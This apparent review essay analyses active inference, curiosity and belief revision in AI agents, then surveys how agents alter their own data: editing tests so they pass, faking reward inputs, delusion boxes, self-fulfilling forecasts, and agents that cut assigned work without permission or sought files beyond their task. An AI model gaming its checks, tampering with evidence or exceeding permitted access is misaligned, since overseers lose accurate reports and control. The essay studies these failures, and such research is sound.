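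However, the agent does not always avoid exploring. When all outcomes are equally preferred, the first term for the indicator is 1.70 and the information gain adds 0.69, for a total of 2.40, the same as for the wall and the screen. The agent is therefore indifferent among the three places and has no reason to avoid or seek information. This is enough to refute the argument that curiosity follows automatically from the theory.

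Proponents of active inference have defended expected free energy in two ways. The more common argument is that an agent that did not expect to minimise its free energy in the future would choose plans that failed to do so, and so would not be the kind of agent the theory describes. Millidge and colleagues reply that this doesn't establish which future quantity the agent should minimise. The second defence derives expected free energy from the Gibbs free energy, which describes systems in a steady state. Millidge and colleagues think this only moves the question, because one must then justify the Gibbs free energy as an objective. They acknowledge that neither objection counts against using an information bonus in practice.

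They propose a different starting point, in which an agent tries to make the future it predicts match the future it desires. Millidge, Seth and Buckley (2021), in *Understanding the origin of information-seeking exploration in probabilistic objectives for control*, develop the idea. An "evidence objective" makes preferred outcomes as likely as possible, so the agent concentrates on whatever it prefers most. A "divergence objective" minimises

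D( p(o | a) ‖ p̃(o) )

so an agent with broad preferences tries to bring about an equally broad range of outcomes. Matching a broad range means keeping the entropy of future observations high, and part of that entropy is information gain. The paper argues that this might also explain why people who face one option that pays 90% of the time and another that pays 10% of the time often choose each in roughly those proportions, when they would earn more by always taking the first.

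The other part of the entropy is noise. With equal preferences over all eleven outcomes, the divergence is 2.40 for the wall, 1.70 for the indicator and only 0.32 for the screen, because the screen covers the most outcomes. An agent with this objective would therefore watch the noisy television. The paper includes the noise term in its algebra but emphasises the information gain. If the agent instead desires a single outcome, the two objectives coincide and the agent no longer has an incentive to explore. The proposal gives the information term a clearer origin than expected free energy does, but it reintroduces the problem that information gain was supposed to solve.

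### An active inference agent that stopped exploring

The theory assumes that an agent can calculate its information gain. Agents built from neural networks have to approximate it, and the approximation can fail badly. In *Deconstructing deep active inference*, Champion, Grześ and colleagues (2023) built such agents step by step and tried five definitions of expected free energy on the simple task of moving a shape around an image. Only the versions that maximised reward solved it.

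One agent that minimised expected free energy settled on repeating the action "down". It became very good at predicting what "down" would do, but gathered too little data on the other actions and remained unsure about them. An otherwise identical agent that maximised reward kept moving left and right and solved the task.

The information term caused this behaviour. It compared one network's prediction of the hidden state with the state another network inferred from the next image, and in this agent it pushed the two to agree. This is the opposite of its role in the formula for G, where a larger change of belief counts in an action's favour. Repeating one action is an easy way to make predictions come true, much like staying in a dark room. "Down" was the least bad action to repeat because its average reward was zero, while the others had negative expected rewards.

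This result concerns one implementation and does not refute the theory. Champion and colleagues conclude that the right form of the information term in deep active inference is still an open question. The case also shows a risk specific to agents that gather their own data. An agent trained on a fixed dataset would have kept seeing examples of all four actions, but this agent's preference for "down" removed the data that could have corrected it. An unlucky first try can similarly make an agent permanently abandon a good source.

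### Whether developers train language models to be curious

The agents in these experiments played games, crossed mazes or controlled simulated bodies. They received explicit bonuses or calculated explicit information terms, so their developers could say exactly what the agents were pursuing. It is much less clear whether the language-model agents of 2026 were built with anything similar.

Curiosity is a research goal for such models, as the title of *Training a Generally Curious Agent* (2025) indicates, but training a model to gather information does not require an intrinsic reward. If a task can only be solved by asking good questions, a reward for solving it already favours good questions. The model then learns to seek information as a means of solving the task, even if it looks curious to a user.

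OpenAI attributed the Hugging Face incident to training that had rewarded persistence, and this explanation does not require a curiosity bonus either. The bandit experiments are also evidence against a strong general bonus, at least in the models tested.

Some models may still have been trained with an intrinsic reward, since developers publish few details of their reward functions. Such a reward could have caused the incidents of 2026, but there is no direct evidence that it did. An ordinary task reward is a simpler explanation, and OpenAI has reported cases in which one led to similar behaviour.

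### Searching when the task gains nothing

The two explanations make different predictions once the task has nothing left to gain. Return to the agent that has to find the right setting for a program and has already read it in the log. A permitted file elsewhere answers an unrelated yes-or-no question on which the agent is at 50/50, and opening the file costs 0.2 points. An agent that values only its task leaves the file closed. Suppose another agent also receives η points for each nat of information. Opening the file is then worth

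0.69η − 0.2

which is positive if η is above about 0.29. If the file is off-limits and the agent expects a penalty of 4 for opening it, η has to exceed about 6. A bonus for information therefore works directly against a penalty for breaking a rule, and it does so even when the task gives the agent no reason to break it.

An agent that receives a bonus for new information gains only a little from reading one file, but a computer holds a great many unrelated facts. The agent stops only when the bonus for the next fact no longer outweighs the effort of finding it. On a large network, reaching that point could take a very long time.

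A researcher who gave agents a finished task and some steps to spare could also distinguish between kinds of bonus by varying what there is to read:

| What drives the agent | An unrelated fact it doesn't know | A copy of a file in its context | A stream of fresh random numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task payoff alone | ignores it | ignores it | ignores it |
| Information gain | reads it once | ignores it | ignores it |
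| Prediction error | reads it once | ignores it | keeps reading |
| A habit of opening files | opens it | opens it | opens it |

The table applies to an agent that incurs a small penalty for reading, knows what each source contains, and accepts that the task is finished. An agent that doubts its answer could open an apparently unrelated file hoping to verify that answer, and it would then be searching for the sake of the task.

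That last assumption makes the Hugging Face incident hard to use as a test. Many agents that kept searching after they had found their flags expected the grader to reject those flags, so they did not consider the task finished. *PrivacyPeek* comes closer to a usable test, but the over-broad requests it counts can be explained without curiosity. An agent would be evidence for a bonus only if it took extra steps to learn something new after accepting its own answer, and then ignored the duplicates.

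## Revising a belief or changing the input

An agent that keeps gathering evidence will eventually observe something that conflicts with its beliefs. Suppose a coding agent believes that its program works, and then a test fails. The agent can revise its belief and conclude that the program has a fault, or it can change the input to try to get a different result. Changing the input can mean sampling new evidence by running another test, or altering what it samples by editing the program or the test, and these two acts have very different consequences.

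| Route | What changes | Example | What the agent learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revising | the belief | concluding that the program has a fault | what its present evidence implies |
| Sampling | the evidence it holds | running a second test | more about the program as it stands |
| Altering | whatever produces the evidence | editing the program or the test | how the edited version behaves |

Sampling a source is information seeking, while altering it is not. An agent that samples too much may read things it shouldn't, but it leaves in place the evidence that could correct it, which altering the source may destroy. One act can both sample and alter a source, as when an agent restarts a server to see whether an error comes back.

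### Direction of fit

Whether the agent should revise or alter depends on whether "the program works" is a belief or a goal. Philosophers call this difference direction of fit and usually trace it to an example that Elizabeth Anscombe published in 1957. A man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the man's basket doesn't match his list, he should change the basket. If the detective's record doesn't match the basket, the detective should correct the record. A belief is like the detective's record, which should match the world, while a desire is like the shopping list, which the world has to come to match.

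A coding agent that repairs its program after a failed test is changing the program to meet a goal, like a shopper who changes what is in the basket to match a list. If the agent instead edits the test so that it can report success, it is tampering with the evidence for its report, like a detective who records what the shopper buys and then swaps the groceries to match his notes.

Active inference blurs this distinction because it represents both beliefs and preferences as probability distributions. *Active Inference and Human–Computer Interaction* (2024) explains that the agent chooses actions by inferring which ones it would most probably have taken if it had achieved its goals. In *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, Filan gave Kulveit, who studies the theory of agency, an example of the problem. Someone predicts that they will see a cup in their hand, and there is a picture of a cup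 beside them. They could make the prediction roughly true by looking at the picture, but that isn't what they were supposed to do.

In Kulveit's account of preferences, the theory's fixed priors function as desires. These are innate predictions about the body that don't update. A person who gets cold, for example, can't come to expect being cold, so the mismatch between prediction and sensation remains until they act, perhaps by putting on a sweater.

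### Free energy for one reading

A single variable is enough to show how the routes compete. An agent expects a room to be at 20 degrees, and a thermometer reads 16. Precision is the inverse of variance, and it sets how much weight each number carries. The prior has a precision of 1 and the reading a precision of 3. If both uncertainties are Gaussian (bell-shaped), the free energy in nats, leaving out constants, is

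F = ½ · 1 · (μ − 20)² + ½ · 3 · (s − μ)²

where μ is the agent's belief about the temperature and s is the reading. The first term grows as the belief moves away from the prior, and the other grows as it moves away from the reading.

| What the agent does | Belief | Reading | Free energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds its belief | 20 | 16 | 24 |
| Revises its belief | 17 | 16 | 6 |
| Heats the room until the reading matches | 20 | 20 | 0 |

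The revised belief is 17, the average of 20 and 16 weighted by precision, (1 × 20 + 3 × 16) / 4, which is also what Bayes' rule gives. No other belief lowers the free energy below 6, because 6 is the surprise of a reading of 16 under this model, again leaving out constants. Revising a belief can lower free energy only as far as the surprise, and only a different reading can lower the surprise. If heating costs nothing, the agent that minimises free energy therefore heats the room.

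Heating usually carries a penalty. The pull to act is the amount by which free energy falls for each degree that the reading rises. It equals 3 × (μ − s), where μ is the agent's belief and s is the reading. The pull starts at 12 per degree if the agent holds its belief at 20, and at 3 if the agent has revised it to 17. Suppose the penalty is 3.5 per degree of heating. The agent that revises its belief leaves the heater off. The agent that holds its belief at 20 turns the heater on and stops at about 18.8 degrees, where the pull has fallen to 3.5. The two agents behave differently only if the penalty is between 3 and 12, since below 3 both would start heating and above 12 neither would.

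The formula gives the agent no reason to sample. A reading from a second thermometer adds another squared term, which can't lower the total. If the second thermometer also reads 16 and is equally precise, free energy after revision rises from 6 to about 6.9, although the agent now knows more. The second reading raises the precision of the belief from 4 to 7, so its expected information gain is ½ · ln(7/4), or about 0.28 nats. Active inference counts this gain only in expected free energy, which has a separate term for information.

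However, an agent could replace its reading instead of adding to it. If it ignored the first thermometer and relied on one next to the heater that read 20, its free energy would fall to zero while the room stayed cold. Filan's example of the picture of a cup works the same way. Warming the first thermometer by hand would have the same effect, and the formula does not distinguish that from heating the room.

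### What precision does

The agent in the example could revise its belief or hold it. Precision allows everything in between.

| Precision of prior | Precision of reading | Revised belief | Pull if the belief is frozen | Pull after revising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 17 | 12 | 3 |
| 9 | 3 | 19 | 12 | 9 |
| 1 | ⅓ | 19 | 1.3 | 1 |
| 1 | 9 | 16.4 | 36 | 3.6 |

An agent with a more precise prior revises its belief less and has a stronger pull to act. In the limit of infinite precision, the belief doesn't move at all and the pull is 12, the same as for the frozen agent, whose prior is fixed. But with heating at 3.5 per degree, a prior precision above about 1.24 is enough to make even the revising agent turn on the heater, so slight overconfidence can have the same effect as being unable to revise.

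Doubting the thermometer also leaves the belief close to 20, but it weakens the pull, because the agent has little reason to respond to a reading it distrusts. So two agents whose beliefs both stay close to 20 may behave quite differently afterwards. Trusting the thermometer more moves the belief further and raises the pull slightly, up to a limit of 4, because the agent still considers a cold room improbable.

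A language model has no explicit precisions, but researchers can estimate something similar by varying the evidence and measuring how much the model's answers change.

### The argument from fixed weights

In a 2026 forum post, Bulatova proposed an explanation, based on active inference, for why capable agents go beyond their tasks. The argument starts from the claim that an agent can reduce free energy either by changing its model of the world or by acting on the world. A language model's weights stay the same during a run, so it can adapt only through its context, and instructions in the context lose influence as more text accumulates. Bulatova argues that the agent therefore acts on the world instead. The post suggests experiments but reports none, and it describes the existing evidence as consistent with the idea but not a test of it.

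The premise about weights is right for ordinary use. Bulatova also acknowledges that developers change the weights between runs, which is too late to help an agent that has just met an obstacle.

The claim about two channels is less secure because it counts both sampling and altering as "action". Even if being unable to revise a belief did push an agent to act, the agent might just read another file. It is also unclear whether language-model agents reduce free energy at all. Pretraining adjusts the weights to make human-written text less surprising, but during a run, an ordinary harness does not calculate a mismatch or choose actions to shrink it. A model might have learned to do something similar, but that would need separate evidence.

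Bulatova's version avoids this problem. A model continues the text in its context, and in human writing a description of a security flaw is often followed by someone using the flaw. A context full of such descriptions could therefore make the model more likely to keep acting than to stop. Bulatova compares this to the behaviour of patients with frontal-lobe damage who pick up and use whatever objects are in front of them. The comparison illustrates the idea but is not evidence about language models.

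The weakest step in the original argument is inferring fixed beliefs from fixed weights. In the thermometer example, the belief moves from 20 to 17 while the formula and both precisions stay the same. Active inference itself distinguishes inferring the present state of the world from learning a model's parameters, and an agent can do the first without the second. Similarly, a language model's context can hold a changing belief while its fixed weights hold the procedure for changing it.

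Some research supports this objection. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) reviews work showing that transformers, the type of network behind current language models, can approximate Bayesian inference in context if developers train them for it. Other researchers have interpreted the way ordinary language models learn from examples in a prompt as implicit Bayesian inference. Learning in context is a form of meta-learning, in which slow training produces a system that learns quickly without further training. Bulatova would reply that updates made in context are too weak, or fade too soon, to have the same effect as changing the weights, a claim that experiments would have to test.

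### Experiments on belief revision

Filbry and colleagues asked models for explicit probabilities and compared them with what Bayes' rule requires. In one test, a model had to assign an invented protein to one of eight classes, using the results of up to six experiments. The prompt gave it the prior and the information needed to work out how likely each result was. Without reasoning, the models soon gave wrong probabilities. By the end, the probability they gave the true class was at least 30 percentage points lower than that of a Bayesian program choosing its own experiments. With reasoning, the three models that supported it came close to the correct probabilities, and Gemma 4 31B matched the program throughout.

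A harder version had no exact formula for the answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified that it needed a simulation but couldn't run one, and it sometimes reported made-up results. It matched the Bayesian program once it could run Python. Its weights were the same in both cases, so fixed weights don't prevent accurate belief revision.

These conditions are favourable because the prompts included the probabilities and a request to update. An ordinary agent has to notice for itself that a result bears on something it believes. In a game of twenty questions, where the models had to judge the probabilities themselves, Gemma 4 31B stayed mostly consistent for only about ten questions.

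A strong prior can also outweigh the data. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, gave agents 18 questions about gene activity in single cells, with data files to analyse. They then edited the files so that the evidence supported a different answer, and checked each edit with a statistic chosen beforehand. Agents running on three Claude models, including Opus 5.5, followed the edited data in 61% of runs and kept the original answer in 30%.

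The agents could read the data. When Zhang and Li replaced the gene names in ten questions about particular genes with meaningless codes, the share of runs that followed the reversed evidence rose from 58% to 93%. In the thermometer example, this corresponds to lowering the precision of the prior without changing the reading. Keeping a textbook answer isn't always a mistake, since a biologist might also distrust data that contradict well-established facts. The study also doesn't calculate how much a well-informed agent would have changed its belief under Bayes' rule. But in most runs that kept the original answer, the agent never mentioned a conflict, which suggests that it hadn't deliberately decided to distrust the data.

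Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, found the opposite error. Five leading models chose experiments in seven datasets, on problems such as improving a protein or a catalyst. A rational agent can't predict which way its beliefs will move next, because if it could, it would already have changed them. The models' beliefs did move predictably, with high probabilities tending to fall after new data and low ones to rise, which is a sign of overreaction. The effect was largest after the first batch of results and appeared even when the prompt included full chemical names and descriptions.

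The two results can both be right. Zhang and Li's agents often knew the standard answer, while those of Akke and colleagues had only a general idea of which combinations might work. The studies also used different measurements. Akke and colleagues had a language model identify beliefs in the reasoning traces, although the results agreed fairly well with beliefs inferred from the models' choices. Neither study supports a general claim that agents cling to their beliefs or give them up too easily.

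A larger study, *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026), examined whether agents use their evidence at all. It ran agents more than 25,000 times on scientific tasks and classified the steps in their reasoning. In 68% of traces, an agent gathered a result and went on without using it, and in 71% it never updated a belief. Refuting evidence led to a revision in 26%. These figures overstate the problem to some extent. Unused evidence was most common, at 82%, in tasks that mainly required following a procedure, where there may have been little to revise. The steps were classified by Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the three models tested, which could only see revisions that the agent had written down. The models tested, which also included GPT-4o, are no longer current.

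### Beliefs in a long context

Long contexts can change a model's beliefs considerably. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models the same questions before and after various activities. After ten rounds of debate about moral dilemmas and safety, GPT-5's stated beliefs had shifted in 54.7% of cases. After reading long political texts, Grok 4's had shifted in 27.2%. When models searched for material themselves, the condition closest to an agent's ordinary work, their stated political beliefs shifted in 1.7% to 10.8% of cases, and the choices they made with tools shifted in 8.1% to 24.7%.

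These shifts are evidence that a model with fixed weights can move away from its initial beliefs, but they are not necessarily improvements. Most of the questions were about values and politics, where there is no correct posterior to compare with. *BeliefShift* (2026) usefully distinguishes revision caused by new evidence from drift that is not based on new information. An agent could be poor at revising its beliefs in response to evidence and also prone to drift.

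The results also don't show whether updates fade. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 changed their actions more as persuasion continued from two rounds to ten, but each round added new arguments. To test for fading, researchers could present evidence once, follow it with unrelated text, and check whether the model still acts on it. *Persona-Conditioned Risk Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a simulated gambling study in which GPT-4.1, playing a poor person, showed almost no change in risk-taking over a session. This suggests that the model updated only weakly on outcomes, though the outcomes may also have given it little reason to change.

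Beliefs formed in one context get lost between runs. When Filbry and colleagues asked for related probabilities in separate conversations, the answers contradicted one another in over half of the scenarios for almost every model and rule they tested. Within one conversation, Gemini's contradiction rate fell to 10%, and Gemma's answers contradicted one another in only one of 30 scenarios.

Developers have responded by having agents write their beliefs down. The forecasting agent in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) keeps a probability, the main evidence on each side and a list of open questions, and updates them after every search. *EvoBelief* (2026) stores tested beliefs outside the model and reuses them on new tasks without changing any weights. *Belief-State Engine* (2026) argues that no amount of reasoning over a raw log can recover what Bayesian updating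 provides. The protein experiments are evidence against this for small problems, though it may hold for long and disorderly logs.

### Whether a stuck belief leads to action

Bulatova's conclusion also requires that agents act more when they fail to revise. The most direct evidence comes from *Seeing Isn't Believing* (Wang, Leong and colleagues, 2026), which studied agents in a text-based simulation of household tasks. In one case, an agent saw a knife on a countertop, reasoned that it still had to find a knife, and searched for one. The researchers collected 100 such cases and measured the agents' beliefs by how strongly the model favoured "yes" over "no" when asked about the relevant fact. The agents typically formed a wrong expectation right after acting, and the next observation shifted it too little to correct it.

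A stale belief did produce an unnecessary action, as Bulatova would predict, but the action was a search, and fixed weights weren't the cause. When Wang and colleagues added a description of the true situation to the context, agents with the same weights formed correct beliefs and succeeded much more often. The description may also have helped by pointing out which fact mattered. A more realistic method, requiring the agent to state what it expected and compare that with what it observed, raised DeepSeek V3.2's success rate by only 0.7 to 3.1 percentage points over a standard prompt.

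*Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) describes an agent that spent 83% of its steps on tests and none on stating and updating a belief. This agent also seems to have sampled instead of revising its beliefs, although it may have updated them without writing them down.

Other agents ignored the conflict. When Zhang and Li deleted the data on the gene PECAM1, one agent noted that the gene was missing and still gave it as the answer. An audit of all 2,944 runs found no attempt to reach outside the agents' workspace or get the benchmark's answers. The audit covered access but not edits to the data files, so it can't rule out every kind of alteration. Unresolved problems led research agents in *Into the Unknown* (2026) to do less. They accepted results as satisfactory despite contradictory evidence, and some reduced their assigned work without permission.

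An agent that minimises free energy would reduce a mismatch of 24 if it easily could. A language model can leave the mismatch alone, because it has no tendency to resolve contradictions in its context unless training has given it one. An agent may work hard to remove a mismatch when it is under pressure to pass a test, but may not bother if it can submit an answer anyway. In the Hugging Face incident, many agents kept working for days on a mistaken belief about the grader. They had no easy way to test that belief, so the incident is weak evidence about whether they could have revised it.

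Bulatova's other evidence is indirect. The software companies Vercel and GitHub reported that their agents did better with fewer tools, but that concerns task success rather than unauthorised actions. Akke and colleagues provide some support for the version of the argument without free energy. They found that models chose experiments close to those already in their context and explored more widely without that history. The context clearly steered the models, but here it narrowed their search.

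To test the argument, Bulatova proposes giving agents more tools and longer contexts and counting unrequested actions. An increase would be hard to interpret, because more tools give an agent more ways to take such actions, whatever its beliefs are. A better test would keep the tools, weights and number of steps the same and vary only how well the agent can revise its beliefs. After each step, one group would get an accurate statement of what its evidence implies, and another would get irrelevant text of the same length. The researcher would count separately how often agents sample their surroundings and how often they alter them. If the argument is right, the group with accurate statements should alter its surroundings less often. If that group only samples less often, stale beliefs lead agents to search needlessly but not to alter their surroundings.

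### Language models as atypical active inference agents

The idea of applying active inference to language models predates the agents of 2026. In *Predictive Minds*, Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov (2023) argue that language models already resemble active inference systems in most respects. Training gives them a model that predicts their input, and their output affects the world when people publish it or act on it. In 2023 they lacked a fast loop from their actions back to their perceptions. *Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs*, a forum version of the argument, also says that GPT can't yet perceive the impact of its acts.

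Agents now close that loop within a run, since a coding agent often reads the result of a command within seconds. Kulveit and colleagues had already counted learning in context and web search as a minimal version of the loop. They were more interested in a loop through training, in which a model's actions after release shape its successors. They expected this to happen if developers trained new models on text that older ones had published, fine-tuned models on conversations with users, or updated models continuously while people were using them.

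The loop through training is harder to assess. Reinforcement learning on computer tasks lets an agent's actions affect its later weights, but this happens before release. Agents left thousands of messages on a public wiki in 2026, which could reach later models if developers don't filter them out. That would be an example of the first path, but there is no evidence that it has happened.

Kulveit and colleagues predicted that a tighter loop between acting and observing the results would make models more aware of themselves and give them a drive to make the world match their predictions. The agents of 2026 do change their surroundings, but this only weakly supports the prediction, because rewarding them for completing tasks would have the same effect. Ordinary pretraining doesn't reward a model for making text more predictable, because the text already exists when the model predicts it. Reinforcement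 learning does credit actions for their effects, but usually only for effects that bring reward. The predicted drive would be more likely if training rewarded actions for making later observations easier to predict, as it did for the surprise-minimising agent that learned to play Tetris.

A language model's output becomes part of its own input, and Kulveit and colleagues compare this to a person who can't tell their own actions from outside influences. They suggest that separating the model's text from the user's might help. The comparison applies directly to agents that keep notes. Current harnesses label tool results, but a note that an agent saved earlier comes back as the content of a file, much like any other evidence.

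In the thermometer example, suppose the agent writes down its initial guess of 20 and later mistakes the note for a second reading with a precision of 3. Its belief becomes about 18.3 instead of 17, and the pull to act on the real thermometer rises from 3 to about 6.9. This exceeds the heating penalty of 3.5 per degree, so the agent now turns on the heater. The agent revised its belief correctly given what it took the note to be, and its weights were not involved.

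## Agents that alter the source of their own data

An agent alters the source of its data when it changes whatever produces its later observations. It can do this in three ways, which differ in what those observations reflect.

| What the agent changes | In a cold room | In a software project | What later readings reflect |
|---|---|---|---|
| The world the data describe | turns on the heater | repairs the program | the facts, which are now different |
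| The sensor or record | warms the thermometer by hand | edits the test | the agent's own edit |
| The people or systems that produce the data | talks the caretaker into rounding readings up | persuades the reviewer to overlook failures | a mixture of the facts and the agent's influence |

One act can have several of these effects. The agents that posted on a public wiki in 2026, for example, changed both a record and what other agents did next.

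### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), ask what different agents would do if they could rewrite their own observations. They imagine a "delusion box" between the agent and the rest of the world. The world sends out an observation oᵉ, and the agent receives

o = d(oᵉ)

where d is a program that the agent chooses at each step. At the start, d passes everything through unchanged. The agents have unlimited computing power and differ in what they value.

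A reinforcement-learning agent receives its reward as part of its observation, so it can set the box to show the maximum reward of 1 at every step. Let P be the probability it gives to the box existing, and r̄ the average reward it can earn without the box. Using the box earns at least P on average. Leaving it alone earns at most P · r̄ + (1 − P), even if honest work would earn the full 1 in a world with no box. The agent therefore starts using the box, at the latest, when

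P > 1 / (2 − r̄)

An agent that earns 0.5 honestly has to be about 67% sure that the box exists, and one that earns 0.9 about 91% sure.

A goal-seeking agent counts its goal as reached when its observations match it, and the value of reaching it halves with each step of delay. If the agent needs four steps to reach the goal but can use the box to fake the observations in one, it uses the box once P exceeds 1/8. A prediction-seeking agent earns a point for each observation it predicts correctly. It sets the box to produce a simple sequence and blocks observations from the world, which would only cause it to make mistakes.

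The knowledge-seeking agent tries to rule out as many environments as it can. It wrote the box's program, so it already knows what the box will show. While the box is on, the agent cannot distinguish between two environments that differ only behind it. Ring and Orseau conclude that this agent "will not consistently use" the box, which allows for occasional use. They suggest that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence.

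### What the result assumes

Ring and Orseau argue for their conclusions but do not prove them. Their argument about knowledge also concerns an agent that can already predict how the true environment will respond to its actions, though they expect an agent that is still learning to end up behaving the same way.

Their environments contain no randomness, so every surprising observation rules out some hypotheses about the environment. Their knowledge-seeking agent seeks entropy, so noise can distract it. In a grid-world experiment in *AIXIjs* (2017), two agents of this kind stopped exploring to watch a source of random signals next to the starting square. A delusion box with access to random numbers would probably also trap such agents, but probably not the later information-seeking agent of *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*.

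The ideal agent also knows everything its own program implies and remembers every program it has written. A real agent could set the box to run a calculation too long for the agent to predict, so the results would keep surprising it. It might learn some mathematics but nothing about the world behind the box. A language-model agent may lose track of an edit when the harness shortens its context, and later treat the edited file as new evidence.

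In the original argument, using the box is safe. Ring and Orseau then add a danger by letting the environment rewrite the agents' code. In a simplified case, the reinforcement-learning agent behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to keep its code intact. The prediction-seeking agent faces a conflict between using the box and protecting its code, because the box hides threats to that code. The knowledge-seeking agent still has no use for the box, but it becomes more cautious.

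Even if all the assumptions hold, the result covers only faked observations. A knowledge-seeking agent could still take the thermometer apart, or provoke people to see how they react, because both would teach it something. In *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), Bill Hibbard raises the more practical objection that knowledge-seeking agents have very specialised aims, and developers need a way to prevent self-delusion in agents that do other jobs.

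### Forecasts that change what they forecast

An agent can alter the source of its data through its predictions, without changing its sensors. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) study forecasts that influence the outcome they predict. In their example, a bank predicts that an applicant is likely to default and charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

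Suppose the bank gives a group of similar borrowers one forecast, and the feedback works like this:

default rate = 0.2 + 0.6 × forecast

The bank scores its forecasts by their average squared difference from the outcomes, where a default counts as 1 and repayment as 0.

| Forecast | Resulting default rate | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 0.200 |
| 20% | 32% | 0.232 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.250 |
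| 100% | 80% | 0.200 |

If the bank starts with a forecast of 20%, it observes 32% of borrowers defaulting and raises its forecast to 32%. The default rate then rises to about 39%, and further rounds of retraining bring both numbers towards 50%. At 50% the forecast matches the default rate, so the bank has no reason to change it. Perdomo and colleagues call such a forecast performatively stable, because no other forecast has a lower error on the data it produces. A performatively optimal forecast has the lowest error when each forecast is judged on the data that it would itself produce.

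In this example, the stable forecast has the highest error of all and leaves borrowers much worse off than a forecast of zero would. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) prove in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that this can happen even when there is only one stable forecast and retraining reliably leads to it. They compare stable models to people in an echo chamber, whose ideas seem right only among those who repeat them. Under certain conditions, Perdomo and colleagues prove a limit on how far apart stable and optimal forecasts can be, and this limit shrinks as feedback weakens. But Miller and colleagues point out that the limit is often too loose to rule anything out, and that a stable forecast can have the highest possible error even when feedback is weak and the loss function is well behaved. The outcome depends on how strong the feedback is relative to properties of the loss function, such as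 how sharply it curves.

Retraining may also never settle. Suppose a road jams whenever a model forecasts that it will probably be clear, and stays clear whenever the model forecasts that it will probably jam. Each retraining then reverses the forecast, and the new forecast is also wrong.

Miller and colleagues recommend that a learner anticipate its own effects and minimise the resulting error directly. This would move the bank away from 50%, but the score is equally good at 0% and 100%. A bank that cared only about accuracy would be indifferent between 20% and 80% of its borrowers defaulting. Anticipating feedback therefore avoids the bad stable forecast by giving the learner a reason to steer people, but the score does not determine the direction. Methods that look for stability have a related weakness, since they may favour models that produce less varied data (*When Predictions Shape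 Reality*, 2026).

### How a training algorithm can reveal an incentive

Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in a learner's data caused by its own behaviour. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) ask when a learner will exploit such shifts. For example, a news service scored on how well it predicts clicks could raise its score by improving its predictions or by driving away readers who are hard to predict. The shift can also be welcome, as when a collision warning prevents the predicted crash.

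An incentive for a behaviour is present if the behaviour would raise the learner's score, and revealed if the learner would learn the behaviour given enough capacity and training. Krueger and colleagues built two tests simple enough that a learner should act on any incentive revealed by its training.

In one example, a learner predicts two random numbers that each average zero, so the intended answer is zero for both. If its guess for one number is above 0.5, the other number has no variance in the next round. Guessing just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error in the current round. If the other number normally has a variance of 1, the guess also lowers the expected squared error in the next round by 1. Ordinary training, which adjusts each guess to reduce the present error, almost never led to this trick.

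The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. They left the measure of error unchanged. A learner that had made its own data easier to predict now looked more skilful, so the algorithm copied it. With large populations, learners often failed the test.

In the other test, an agent plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers its present reward by 0.5 and raises its next reward by 1. An agent trained only on present reward should defect, but population-based training again often produced cooperation.

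Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action, sometimes failed even without a population. In three of five runs, it kept cooperating about 80–90% of the time. The agent usually repeated its last move, so it mostly received rewards of 0 for cooperating after cooperating and −0.5 for defecting after defecting. This made cooperating look better for the present reward than it was. An agent can therefore invest in its future data without planning ahead, because its habits limit what it observes.

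Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news service whose recommendations changed readers' interests and affected who kept reading. Over 20 trials, population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but also caused larger changes in interests and faster changes in the audience. These extra changes appeared only in recommenders with more than 60% accuracy. The researchers had built the feedback into the simulation, so the experiment shows that a training algorithm can amplify it, but does not estimate the effect in real news services.

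Their remedy, context swapping, moves learners between copies of the environment, so a learner that improves its surroundings leaves the benefit to another learner. Swapping brought the results of both simple tests close to ordinary ones, although small populations with very frequent copying still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Swapping did not work well in the news simulation.

Context swapping also assumes that the copies can't influence one another. This assumption fails when agents share a message board or a public wiki, because an agent in a fresh copy can still read what the others left. For language-model agents, the results matter most for effects that carry over between runs. Within a run, the incentive isn't hidden, because reinforcement learning on a long task already rewards early actions for their later consequences.

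### Tampering with the inputs of a reward function

An agent trained on reward might also alter the information that software uses to calculate the reward. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) distinguish this from changing the reward function itself. For example, a self-driving car that exploits a GPS fault to appear to be at its destination does not change the reward program, but gives it a false location.

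In one example, an agent earns reward for moving diamonds, but not rocks, to a goal area. The reward function uses the image from the agent's camera. The agent can visit a square that adds a fake diamond to its view, like a small picture taped to the lens. It gets the highest observed reward by covering its whole view with fake diamonds and then walking to the goal area, without delivering anything.

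If an agent and its reward function use the same camera, the agent has somewhat less reason to tamper with it, because fake pictures would also hide things the agent needs to see. If the agent has a separate, clear view, it can falsify the reward function's input and still get accurate information itself. A coding agent is often in this position, since it can edit a test without losing its information about why the program failed.

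Everitt and colleagues analyse two remedies. One gives the reward function the agent's whole history of actions and observations, so it can withhold reward from any agent that visited the fake-diamond square. A suitable function exists whenever some fixed way of acting reliably completes the task. But a function that rewards only one way of acting has little use, because the developer could program those actions directly.

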